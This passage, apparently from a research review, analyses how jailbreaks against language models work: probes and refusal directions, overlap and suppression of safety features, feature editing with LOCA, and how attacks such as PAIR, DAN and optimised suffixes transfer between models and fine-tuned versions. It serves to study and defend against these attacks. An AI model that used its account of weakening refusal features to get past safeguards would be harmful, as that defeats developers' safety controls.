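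They then focused on Llama 3.1 8B, removing one part of the prompt, recording the model's internal outputs, and substituting these into a run on the full prompt. When the removed part was the scenario, substituting the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 cut harmful answers by 56.2 points. When it was the closing instructions, the largest cut from any single site was 33.3 points, from the feed-forward network in layer 10.

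Their interventions, which shifted activations to undo the scenario's effect, restored many refusals but also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 points on Gemma. This also bears on Ball and colleagues' argument, because an intervention can evidently stop jailbreaks by making a model refuse more often in general.

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, found a similar loss of information in probes that read only the last prompt token. The probes, trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts for three models, caught about 95% of new harmful requests but only 64% to 87% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. Making the probes larger did not reliably help.

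Doda could locate the original harmful request in 279 of the missed jailbreaks, and the same probes flagged it in all of them. This result is less impressive because individual tokens often trigger the probes. Flagging any prompt with at least one high-scoring token caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every prompt in a set of harmless questions that sound risky.

Following the activations through the prompt worked better than last-token probes. Doda built one statistical model of how activations change from token to token in plain harmful prompts and another for harmless prompts, then checked which fitted a new prompt better. This caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the risky-sounding questions, compared with 23% to 36% for the probes.

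The method was not tested on harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates, so it may partly detect the templates. It also predicts whether a prompt contains a harmful request, not whether the model will answer it. That may be enough for a developer who wants to block attempts, but not for an attacker choosing among jailbreaks.

These results make Ball and colleagues' finding about perceived harm harder to interpret. They measured perceived harm around the end of the instruction, which in many jailbreaks comes after the surrounding story or rules. A low reading there could mean that the model never represented the request as harmful, or that it did so earlier and the signal had faded.

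### After the reply has begun

Some signals appear only once the model starts replying. *HARC* measured the harmfulness and refusal directions again during the reply. On both Llama and Qwen, replies to DAN and PAIR had similar readings to other harmful replies. Replies to CodeAttack had lower readings, but they no longer looked harmless.

*HARC* interprets this as the model recognising harmful content as it generates it. The refusal reading is harder to interpret because it was high while the model was complying. Each group's reading was also taken at the token where it peaked, which makes the signal look stronger than it would at a fixed position. *HARC* also uses these directions to train models to refuse, but the readings are less useful for prediction because they come after the model has started to answer.

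Waiting for the first words of the reply may only slightly improve predictions of which requests will succeed for a given model and attack. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, the AUROC of the word-based score, calculated separately for 12 combinations of model and attack and then averaged, rose from 0.705 before the first token to 0.717 over the first five. The AUROC for all combinations pooled together rose more, from 0.680 to 0.771. Some combinations succeeded far more often than others, and most of the pooled gain seems to come from telling the combinations apart rather than from telling which requests succeed within one combination.

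The score agreed with projections onto the refusal direction in 10 of the 12 combinations, meaning that more compliant wording went with a lower projection. Both exceptions were on Qwen 2.5 7B. The score also responded to the format of the attack. A rule that stopped any reply showing no early sign of refusal stopped none of the replies to plain harmless requests, but 46% of the replies to harmless requests written in the format of an attack.

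### Dangerous actions in harmless words

A harmfulness reading depends on the kind of harm its builder had in mind. In *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied instructions to household robots. Some are openly destructive, such as setting fire to a curtain. Others sound ordinary but are dangerous to carry out, such as microwaving an egg. Wang and colleagues call the second kind physical jailbreaks, although nobody is trying to get past a refusal. They labeled instructions by whether they are dangerous, not by whether a model would follow them.

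On four Qwen 2.5 models, probes trained on openly harmful instructions detected 87% to 91% of new instructions of that kind, but only 20% to 33% of harmful instructions that sounded ordinary. Probes trained on the ordinary-sounding instructions detected 68% to 85% of the openly harmful ones. The models' internal representations of the two kinds therefore overlap but are not identical. However, the researchers used a list of 25 keywords to separate the two kinds, so the probes trained on openly harmful instructions may have relied partly on those words.

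Probes trained on both kinds did much better, catching 79% to 82% of the ordinary-sounding dangers and wrongly flagging 12% to 14% of safe instructions. A classifier that used only the words caught 70% of those dangers and wrongly flagged about 20% of safe instructions.

To rule out such shortcuts, Wang and colleagues built 10,000 instructions whose danger depends on the combination of an object and a place, not on either alone. A word-based classifier did no better than chance. On combinations missing from its training data, a probe of the 3-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.398 for a probe trained on arbitrary labels. The model therefore represents something about physical danger, but a probe for openly harmful text would mostly fail to detect it.

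### Which attacks each reading can foresee

Internal readings fail in different ways on different attacks:

| Kind of attack | Harmfulness reading | Refusal reading at the end of the prompt | What they can foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | Lower on most models | Falls further for suffixes that work | Which suffixes are stronger, but poorly on models where few succeed |
| Role-play around a visible request | High at the request | Falls | The attempt from the first reading, perhaps the outcome from the second |
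| Rewritten request (PAIR) | Low on Llama, higher on Qwen | Active | Little, since the first can suggest a harmless prompt and the second a refusal |
| Request disguised as code | Low | Low | Almost nothing before the reply begins |
| Dangerous action in ordinary words | Mostly missed by probes for open harm | Not measured | The danger, if the probe has learned from similar actions |

Comparing the two readings could help detect some of these attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, plain harmful prompts have high readings on both directions and harmless prompts have low readings on both. A large mismatch would therefore be suspicious, and checking for one would catch both DAN and PAIR. It would miss CodeAttack, which has low readings on both directions. *HARC* does not test whether a mismatch separates successful attacks from failed ones, and the less distinct readings on Qwen suggest that any such rule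 would need adjusting for each model.

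## Whether jailbreaks exploit overlap between features in language models

In small image classifiers, the overlap between class directions determines which perturbations work best. The same idea could explain jailbreaks. If a language model stores "fiction" and "harmful request" along overlapping directions, a story wrapped around a request could change the model's reading of harm, even though the story is irrelevant to how harmful the request is. For this to be how jailbreaks work, five things have to be true:

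1. Language models store unrelated features along overlapping directions.
2. The overlaps are stable, so that someone can measure them once and rely on them later.
3. Ordinary text can trigger them, without anyone editing the activations.
4. Refusal or harmfulness is among the features they affect.
5. Actual jailbreaks work this way.

There is good evidence that features in language models overlap, but little evidence that jailbreaks exploit this overlap. The best experiments on real jailbreaks suggest that the features that normally cause refusal are simply less active.

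### Overlapping features with unrelated meanings

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, searched two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, for features that overlap but are unrelated in meaning. Using published sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features each, they measured the overlap between pairs of features as the cosine similarity of their directions. To measure similarity in meaning, they had GPT-4o-mini describe each feature from the text that activates it, then compared the descriptions with a text-embedding model.

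Strong overlap between features is rare. In a typical layer of Pythia, 85.5% of feature pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.1. But there are so many pairs that Gong and colleagues still collected 459,229 that overlapped by more than 0.4, had dissimilar descriptions and had a counterpart in both models. One pair consisted of a feature for references to New Guinea and a feature for file compression terms.

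Two language models checked these pairs for less obvious connections, and at least one model found a plausible connection in 27.7% of them. For example, a feature for playing cards overlapped with one for economics studies, where Card is an author's name. In a separate test, GPT-5-mini compared strongly overlapping pairs with weakly overlapping pairs whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. It picked the strongly overlapping pair as more related 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Overlap therefore partly reflects connections that the descriptions miss, but most of it remains unexplained.

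Gong and colleagues take the pairs found in both models as evidence that overlaps are stable. But they do not estimate how many matches would occur by chance, and a dictionary of 32,768 features has more than 500 million possible pairs.

They then tested whether overlap affects the output. They picked a target feature and added the direction of an unrelated feature to the activations. The next-word predictions moved towards the target's typical words, and moved further when the overlap was greater. This was almost bound to happen, because if two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 10 units of one also adds 4 units of the other.

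A second kind of steering fits the theory less well. Gong and colleagues took the words that most activate the overlapping feature and used gradients to turn them into steering directions. The effects were about ten times larger but barely depended on the amount of overlap, and directions from the target's own words worked less well than those from the overlapping features. Something other than the measured overlap must explain much of this effect.

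### Triggering the overlaps with text

Someone writing a jailbreak can change only the text. To imitate this, Gong and colleagues began unfinished sentences with short snippets that strongly activate an overlapping feature. In the two small models, this again moved the predictions towards the target feature. The shift was larger when the features overlapped more, but smaller than with steering.

They next tried words from the two small models on three larger chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 9B. They measured how often prepending a word brought words of the target type into the model's top 30 predictions, and compared this with the rate for random words that no overlapping feature had supplied.

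| Target words | Llama 8B, overlapping | Llama 8B, random | Llama 70B, overlapping | Llama 70B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 20.8% | 18.2% | 28.2% | 24.5% |
| Science | 20.1% | 17.9% | 48.2% | 42.2% |
| Numbers | 31.9% | 30.6% | 8.9% | 7.1% |
| Colours | 22.0% | 21.0% | 19.1% | 18.4% |
| Time | 25.6% | 26.0% | 36.9% | 37.7% |

The gains for locations, science and numbers were statistically significant but small, between 1.3 and 6.0 percentage points. Colours showed no significant gain on any of the three larger models, and time words showed none on either Llama model. Gong and colleagues also list people, animals and emotions among the types that did not carry over well, though the results for these types were mixed. For example, animal words showed gains of one to three points on all three models.

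Other results from the same experiment make it doubtful that overlap caused even these gains. The overlaps came from the two small models, so the effect should be clearest there. Yet words from features that overlap with science did worse than random words on Pythia (23.1% against 28.6%), and number words did worse than random words on GPT-2 (30.3% against 34.7%). On Gemma, prepending actual animal words brought animals into the top predictions less often than prepending random words did. The groups of words may also differ in other ways, such as how common the words are.

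Steering the larger models worked much better than prepending text. Gong and colleagues report a success rate above 95% for locations, names and emotions. But they edited the activations directly and searched for an effective direction and strength.

None of these experiments involved a jailbreak. The outcome was always a shift in the next predicted word, such as a slightly higher probability of "Paris", and that kind of shift does not make a model more likely to answer a harmful request.

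### Whether other directions affect refusal

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested whether steering a model towards behaviours other than refusal changes its refusals. A steering vector is a direction that developers add to a model's activations to strengthen a trait. Li and colleagues built vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness by averaging the difference between activations on answers that show the trait and answers that don't. They added these vectors to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters while prompting the models with two simple jailbreak templates.

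Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The vector's geometry predicted which would happen more reliably than the trait's meaning did. For one of the two templates, the cosine similarity between a vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects on five of the models, but only 2% on the smallest, Qwen 2.5 3B. When Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector along the refusal direction, the effect on attacks shrank, so that part caused at least some of the effect.

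*Steering Externalities* (2026) describes a similar side effect in Llama and Gemma models. The steering vectors were learned from harmless data for purposes such as producing JSON-formatted output, but they weakened refusal and made jailbreaks more successful.

These experiments show that steering along other directions can affect refusal. They are weaker evidence that refusal overlaps with unrelated features, because a steering vector can contain several features at once. Examples of sycophancy show someone agreeing, so a vector built from them may also contain a negative amount of refusal. Suppose the vector consists of 3 units of "flattery" and −1 unit of "refusal", and the two features have orthogonal directions. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is −1/√10, or about −0.32, even though flattery and refusal do not overlap.

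### Overlap and suppression

A jailbreak could lower a model's reading of harm through overlap or suppression. With overlap, the harm feature stays just as active, but an unrelated feature lowers the reading because its direction points partly the opposite way. With suppression, the harm feature itself is less active.

Suppose a model refuses when the projection of its activations onto the harm direction exceeds 3, and a plain request activates the harm feature with a strength of 5. If framing the request as a story also activates a "fiction" feature with a strength of 6, and that feature has an overlap of −0.5 with the harm feature, the projection falls to 5 − 6 × 0.5 = 2 and the model answers. The projection would also be 2, and the model would also answer, if the story instead reduced the harm feature's own strength from 5 to 2. The projection alone is therefore not enough to determine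 which change occurred.

If jailbreaks exploit overlap, someone with the weights could calculate, before writing any prompts, which unrelated topics weaken refusal. If jailbreaks work by suppressing the harm feature, that person would also need to know how the model computes the feature from the text. Telling the two mechanisms apart requires looking at individual features during real jailbreaks.

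### The smallest change that restores refusal

Kumar and Ahuja's method for explaining successful jailbreaks, LOCA, does look at individual features. It edits a jailbreak's activations, in one layer at a time, until the model starts its reply as it did when it refused the plain request:

1. **Match the tokens.** The two prompts differ in length, so LOCA repeats or skips tokens of the plain request until each token of the jailbreak has a counterpart. The closing template tokens are the same in both prompts and need no adjustment.
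2. **Measure the gap.** LOCA compares the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply under the two prompts. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.
3. **Score every possible edit.** An edit changes one token's activation along one sparse-autoencoder direction. LOCA estimates its effect without running the model again for each candidate.
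4. **Make the best edit.** LOCA replaces the activation's projection onto that direction with the projection from the plain request and leaves everything else unchanged.
5. **Repeat.** LOCA recalculates all the scores, because each edit can change the effect of the next.

For token i and direction v, the score is

score(i, v) = (gᵢ · v) × ((h°ᵢ − hᵢ) · v)

Here hᵢ is the jailbreak's activation, h°ᵢ is the matching activation from the plain request, and gᵢ is the gradient, or how quickly the gap changes as hᵢ changes. If moving one unit along v widens the gap by 0.5, and the plain request's projection onto v is 2 units lower than the jailbreak's, the edit should change the gap by 0.5 × (−2) = −1. LOCA picks the most negative score. On Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated and actual changes had a correlation of 0.81 and differed most in the earliest layer tested.

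Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on four models with up to 20 edits per jailbreak. On Llama 3.1 8B, about six edits were enough on average, and LOCA always restored the refusal's first token when it edited at layer 7 or later. The other models needed about 9 to 12 edits, often in later layers. Two earlier methods, adapted for the comparison, often failed even after 20 edits. They average the gradient over all tokens and choose all their edits at once. Versions of LOCA with the same shortcuts also did worse.

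LOCA's main weakness is that it considers only the first token of the reply. Some jailbreaks make the model open with a refusal and then answer anyway. Another tells the model to start with the heading "I.", which matches the "I" of "I cannot". In both cases the gap is small from the start, so LOCA has little to correct, and the test counts a success even if the model goes on to answer. On Llama, 102 of 1,018 eligible jailbreaks produced replies that began with the same word as the refusal, and on Gemma 2 2B about 5.5% did. Kumar and Ahuja also had a judge read complete replies for 50 Llama jailbreaks after 20 edits, and LOCA again did better than the other two methods.

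### What the edits reveal

Kumar and Ahuja looked most closely at the "developer mode" jailbreak, which asked how to buy illegal firearms. Two edits in layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened the feature for harmful requests, and its effect fits suppression because that feature had become too weak. The other weakened the feature for harmless coding requests, and its effect is harder to classify. The coding feature might overlap with harmfulness by accident, or the model might have learned that coding requests are usually safe to answer.

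In layer 3, restoring refusal took five edits, and these look more like evidence of overlap. Four of them weakened features for generic text, for newsletters and website cookies, and, twice, for full stops in writing about chemical companies. None of these has an obvious connection to firearms. The fifth strengthened a feature for harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely, but refusal returned. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they misread that feature.

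These labels also call for caution because LOCA edits the projection onto a feature's direction, which includes interference from other features. A higher reading for "newsletters" therefore does not show that the newsletter feature was active, and lowering that reading changes the readings of other features too. The layer 3 edits are compatible with overlap, but a single prompt with uncertain labels can't establish it.

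One of Kumar and Ahuja's results fits suppression better. LOCA worked just as well when they matched the words of the jailbreak to random words of the plain request. They found this counterintuitive and suggested that most words in a harmful request carry much the same safety-related information. If so, the edits mainly restore a general signal of harm that the jailbreak had weakened, and would not need to undo a clash between particular words.

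### Safety features that other features hold down

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, studied suppression directly. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but approximate a layer's feed-forward network using a few features at a time. They point out that a safety feature can be inactive either because nothing in the prompt activates it or because other active features suppress it.

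The influence of feature s on a later feature f is a dot product:

w = dₛ · e_f

Here dₛ is the direction that s adds to the activation, and e_f is the direction that f reads from it. If w is negative, s lowers f. Swain and Dutta measure the suppression of f by multiplying the size of each negative weight by the activity of the feature it comes from and summing the results.

They first looked for features that refusal depends on. In each of five models with up to 8 billion parameters, they picked 50 features that were more active on refused prompts than on benign ones, then switched each off in turn. Between 78% and 100% of these features, depending on the model, changed at least one refusal into a harmful answer when switched off. This criterion is easy to meet because they tried up to 100 prompts per feature, but switching off the most influential feature overturned 82.5% of the refusals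 tested.

Next they used the rewriting attack PAIR to turn refused requests into successful jailbreaks, and compared the same features before and after. Across three chat models, activity fell in 20 of the 30 features reported, and suppression rose in 19 of those 20. Suppression rose in only two of the ten features whose activity increased. In separate work, many of the features selected by CC-Delta, a defence based on sparse autoencoders, also became less active under jailbreaks.

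To test causation, Swain and Dutta left the prompt unchanged and amplified the features that suppress a given safety feature to eight times their normal activity. The safety feature's activity fell by 42% on average, and 29% of refusals became harmful answers. Amplifying random active features from the same layers reduced the safety feature's activity by 6% and turned 5% of refusals into harmful answers.

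Restoring a single safety feature to its original level during a jailbreak of Gemma 2 2B brought back refusal in only 27 of 182 cases (14.8%). LOCA succeeds more often partly because it edits several features and needs to recover only the first token. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, also found that refusal is spread over many features. When they switched some off, previously inactive ones became active and seemed to compensate.

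Swain and Dutta's results are good evidence that safety features can become less active during successful jailbreaks, but their explanation for the drop is less certain. They measure how strongly a prompt drives a feature by comparing e_f with the whole activation, which already includes what the suppressing features added. This makes it hard to distinguish a feature that is driven but suppressed from one that is not driven. On Gemma 2 2B, a model without chat training, suppression rose at least threefold for all ten features tested, but only three became less active.

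The rewriting could also have made some requests milder. In one case, PAIR changed a request to fabricate a news story into a request for an article about a fictional health scare. A harm feature should respond less to the second request even if nothing suppresses the feature.

Overlap could still play a role even if other features do suppress safety features. The weight w measures how closely the direction that one feature writes aligns with the direction that another reads, so it is a kind of overlap. A negative weight could be an accident of storing too many features in too few dimensions, as the image theory requires. It could also be a useful connection learned in training, such as one that lets the model write crime fiction. Knowing whether the suppressing features are related to safety would help decide between these explanations, but Swain and Dutta don't describe those features in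 detail, as they do for ten of the safety features.

Neither study tested whether these features can predict whether an attack will succeed. Swain and Dutta trained a probe on their measurements of 50 features in Gemma 2 2B. It separated benign prompts from refused harmful ones with an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.657 for the raw activity of the same features. They had also labelled more than 23,000 successful jailbreaks of that model but did not test whether the probe could distinguish these from failed attempts.

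### Whether sparse autoencoders can settle the question

All this evidence about individual features depends on sparse autoencoders or transcoders finding the features that a model uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the random starting point. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features between runs. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to break down activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

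In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in a smaller setting. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

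The stable features mattered far more for reconstructing activations and predicting the next word. The unstable ones mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. This suggests that a feature that strongly affects refusal is probably stable, but LOCA's layer 3 edits may involve unstable features, since two of them concerned full stops. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that even an autoencoder that performs well does not necessarily find the same features again.

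Instability is a particular problem for measuring overlap. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same region of activation space but divide it up differently. Suppose one run describes a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another uses (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Both pairs can describe every point in the plane, but the overlap is 0 in the first run and 0.6 in the second, even though the model is the same. Some of the overlaps that Gong and colleagues measured could therefore come from the autoencoder rather than the model, and they acknowledge that unstable features limit their study.

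Feature labels can also be too narrow. In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) trained a small autoencoder on harmful prompts to Llama 3.2 1B and kept 134 features that responded to meaningful content. Each responded strongly to several categories of harm. Aswal and Hudelot conclude that autoencoders only partly separate the concepts a model stores together. But they trained more than 8,000 features on only 1,500 prompts, so a better autoencoder might separate the concepts more cleanly. Swain and Dutta found some specialised features, such as one for requests to disclose confidential information.

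A test of overlap would be more convincing if it did not depend on naming individual features. Researchers could measure how harmless topics move activations along the refusal direction, use those measurements to predict which topics should weaken refusal, and add those topics to harmful requests. They would also need to check that the topics don't make the requests milder or change what the model is asked to do. None of these studies ran such a test.

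## Predicting which models an attack will carry over to

Researchers can also test the geometric account by comparing whole models, without identifying individual features. If attacks exploit how a model arranges its representations, an attack made for one model should also work on models with a similar arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks on small image networks almost always transferred between networks whose class directions overlapped in the same way. For language models, the account implies that the similarity of two models' representations should predict whether they are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

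### Measuring similarity on harmless prompts

Angell and colleagues tested this on 20 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They could not compare activations directly, because an activation has 2,048 numbers in Llama 3.2 1B and 8,192 in Llama 3 70B. Instead, they compared which prompts each model places close together. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through every model and linked each prompt to the 100 others with the nearest activations. The similarity of two models is then

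similarity = (links found in both models) / (links found in at least one)

Here is an invented example with four prompts and one link per prompt:

| Prompt | Nearest in model A | Nearest in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Tax advice | Pension advice | Bread recipe |
| Pension advice | Tax advice | Tax advice |

The models share three links, and each has one link for tax advice that the other lacks, so the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. Rotating or rescaling all of a model's activations would not change this number, because every prompt would keep the same neighbours. Angell and colleagues used harmless prompts so that the models' refusal behaviour would not affect the measure.

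Angell and colleagues then applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 inputs, and sampled ten replies to each input from every model. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A jailbreak's strength was its average score on one model, the source. It succeeded on another model, the target, if at least one of the target's replies scored 0.5 or higher. For each pair of models, they calculated the AUROC for predicting success on the target from strength on the source, then swapped the models' roles and averaged the two AUROCs.

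This AUROC measures whether two models are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, not how many jailbreaks transfer. A target model that is rarely jailbroken can still have a high AUROC if the few jailbreaks that work on it are also the strongest on the source model.

### What similarity predicted

Very similar models always had a high AUROC, while for dissimilar models it was sometimes low and sometimes high. Similarity therefore supports a confident forecast only when it is high. This pattern would make sense if shared geometry were one of several reasons attacks transfer. For example, an attack could transfer between two models with quite different representations because both had little safety training in the same rare language.

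The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are versions of Llama 70B. The full set of 380 pairs contains only 190 distinct comparisons, because the similarity and the averaged AUROC are the same in either direction.

Models with similar representations also tend to come from the same family. Such models often share training data and safety training, either of which could make them vulnerable to the same jailbreaks even if their representations differed. The 150 small models that Chang and colleagues trained help separate these explanations, because all of them had the same architecture and, in the main experiment, the same safety training examples. Models from separate pretraining runs still had noticeably different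 weaknesses, and sharing pretraining data made little difference.

Repeating a pretraining run with the same random seed made the models' vulnerabilities only slightly more alike than using different seeds did. The vulnerabilities of the repeated runs correlated at 0.844 with those of the original run and with each other, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for copies of one run. Knowing how a developer trained a model is therefore not enough to predict exactly which jailbreaks will carry over to it. A better forecast requires measuring the finished model, for example its activations.

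### Making two models more alike

Angell and colleagues also tried to increase the similarity between models. For three pairs of models from different families, they trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, without showing it how the teacher responds to harmful ones. To preserve the student's own safeguards, they mixed in 5,120 refusals that the student had written before training.

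Training Qwen 2.5 14B to imitate Gemma 2 27B raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Jailbreaks also transferred better from student to teacher. Those that were strong on the trained student had higher average scores on the teacher than those that were strong on the original student, at every threshold for "strong" that Angell and colleagues used. Suffixes optimised against the trained student also worked better on the teacher than those optimised against the original student.

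Angell and colleagues conclude that the added similarity caused the better transfer. Their experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation because they changed one model and measured the effect. But training a student model to imitate another model's answers changes its style and how it interprets instructions, as well as the arrangement of its activations. Transfer also did not closely follow similarity during training, when similarity jumped early and then levelled off. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, while transfer depends on the whole model.

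Another weakness of the test with existing jailbreaks is that their average score on the teacher can rise even though none of them becomes more effective against it. The teacher never changed, but the student's training changed which jailbreaks counted as strong on the student and were therefore included in the average. Suppose two jailbreaks are strong on the original student and score 0.9 and 0.1 on the teacher, for an average of 0.5. If only the first is still strong after training, the average rises to 0.9.

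Jailbreaks found on the student may transfer better because training made it more similar to the teacher, as the geometric account predicts. Or the extra refusals may have made the student harder to jailbreak, so that only jailbreaks that work on almost any model still succeed. Training the student on a third model's answers would help to separate these explanations. If transfer to the original teacher improved just as much, similarity to that teacher could not be the reason.

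### Attacks on inputs and attacks on activations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) try to explain why text jailbreaks transfer between language models while two earlier studies failed to transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models, which take both images and text. They argue that attacks on the input, such as altered pixels or text, can transfer because models trained on similar data compute similar functions. Attacks that change the activations directly should transfer only if the two models' activations line up.

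Their mathematical argument uses two networks that compute the same function in different coordinates. The first turns an input x into an activation φ(x) and reads its output off along a direction w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Suppose one network has the activation φ(x) and the readout direction w, and a second has the activation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the readout direction Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix, such as a rotation. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, including every attacked input. But adding the same vector δ to both networks' activations changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, which are usually different.

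For example, suppose the readout direction is (1, 0) in the first network and (0, 1) in the second. Adding (2, 0) to each network's activations raises the first output by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. An altered input that moves the first network's activations by (2, 0) would move the second network's by (0, 2), so both outputs would rise by 2.

If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the best attack on the first network's activations is as likely to lower the second network's output as to raise it. The average size of its effect there, as a share of the original effect, is about

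√(2 / (πH))

With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1.2%.

The half of the argument about inputs is true by construction, because two networks that compute the same function must respond identically to every input. This does not explain why attacks transfer between real models, which compute different functions. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation, and tested the idea on three kinds of model.

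- **Image classifiers.** They trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed. Altered pixels worked about as well on the other networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Changes to the activations mostly failed to transfer, except occasionally at the first layer, where the networks may not have diverged much yet.
- **Language models.** They optimised soft prompts, which are lists of numbers inserted where the model would normally have the representations of words. On eight models, soft prompts often broke the model they were made for but rarely affected another. For the comparison with text, Gupta and colleagues relied on an earlier study of suffixes on different models.
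- **Vision-language models.** They optimised text suffixes against two models at a time and tested them on 14 others. A single suffix could succeed on anywhere from 0% to 100% of requests, depending on the model, and tended to do better on models built on the same language model as the attacked pair.

The last result suggests why image jailbreaks had failed to transfer between systems. In these systems, an adapter converts the image into activations for the language model, and each system's adapter does this differently. A change to the image therefore behaves like a change to the activations. When Gupta and colleagues optimised the adapter's output activations instead of the image, the attack transferred.

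Soft prompts also transferred when the models' activations were similar. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 closely related models. The same text produced nearly the same activation in any two of them, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Many soft prompts worked as well on the other closely related models as on the one they were made for.

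### Two meanings of similarity

These findings are compatible with Angell and colleagues' because the two studies measure different kinds of similarity. Cosine similarity between two models' activations is high only if the models use the same coordinates. The neighbour measure depends only on how prompts are arranged relative to one another. Rotating the activations of a copied model could reduce its cosine similarity with the original to almost zero, while the neighbour measure would remain 1. A soft prompt would then stop working on the copy, but a text jailbreak would still work once the readout was adjusted to match the rotation.

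Independently developed models can have similarly arranged activations in different coordinates. Gupta and colleagues used centered kernel alignment, another measure that ignores rotations, and found values from about 0.4 to 0.99 between independent models whose cosine similarity was close to zero. A text jailbreak could therefore exploit an arrangement that two models share even when their individual activations look unrelated.

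The explanations for why text jailbreaks transfer still differ. Angell and colleagues attribute it to similar representations, while Gupta and colleagues attribute it to similar input-output behaviour. The rotation example fits both explanations, because the two networks have the same arrangement of representations and the same outputs. Telling the explanations apart would require models that give similar answers but arrange prompts differently, or the reverse.

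### Forecasting transfer to fine-tuned versions

Many companies build products by privately fine-tuning a public model, so an attacker may have the original model but not the product. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that suffixes optimised against a model transferred best to models fine-tuned from it. To test whether the original model's activations could be used to predict which jailbreaks would carry over, they trained linear probes on those activations, using results from several fine-tuned versions, and tested the probes on a version left out of training.

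For Llama 2 7B, the probes were right about 75% of the time or more from roughly the 15th layer onwards, even when the omitted version specialised in mathematics and the others did not. But this accuracy is hard to interpret without the share of jailbreaks that transferred. In the study's main experiment, ordinary optimised suffixes made on Llama 2 7B succeeded on its fine-tuned versions 24% of the time. At that rate, always predicting failure would be right 76% of the time. Still, the probes' accuracy rose with depth, which suggests they learned something from the later layers.

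Another baseline would be each jailbreak's record on the other fine-tuned versions. Tan and colleagues labelled the same jailbreaks on all of them, and a jailbreak that breaks several versions will probably break the next one. The probes are useful only if they predict better than that record does or work on new jailbreaks that have no record. Prediction may also be harder between unrelated models, as when Ball and colleagues tried to explain how well suffixes made on Qwen would work on Llama.

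### Predicting vulnerability from recorded answers

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compare models without looking at activations. They send a new model a few prompts and convert each answer into a list of numbers with a separate text-embedding model. If μⱼ and μ′ⱼ are two models' average answers to prompt j in this form, the distance between the models over m prompts is

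distance = √((1/m) Σ ‖μⱼ − μ′ⱼ‖²)

The method uses these distances to place all the models on an eight-dimensional map. It then predicts how often jailbreaks will succeed on the new model from the success rates of its neighbours on the map, which are already known from full tests.

Helm and colleagues tried this on 79 models, including closed ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One task was to pick out the quarter of models most vulnerable to jailbreaks. They compared the map with direct testing, which uses the attack success rate on the new model for the same few prompts. A language model judged the replies. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a method finds most of the vulnerable models with few false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.25.

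| Prompts sent | Map of answers | Direct testing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The map helps most when direct testing uses very few prompts. Combining the two worked better than either alone, but the advantage over direct testing shrank quickly as the number of prompts grew. With a keyword check as the judge, the combination reduced the average error in the predicted success rate, compared with direct testing alone, by about 5 percentage points at five prompts and by 0.2 points at 50, which is still a small fraction of the 2,622 prompts in a full test.

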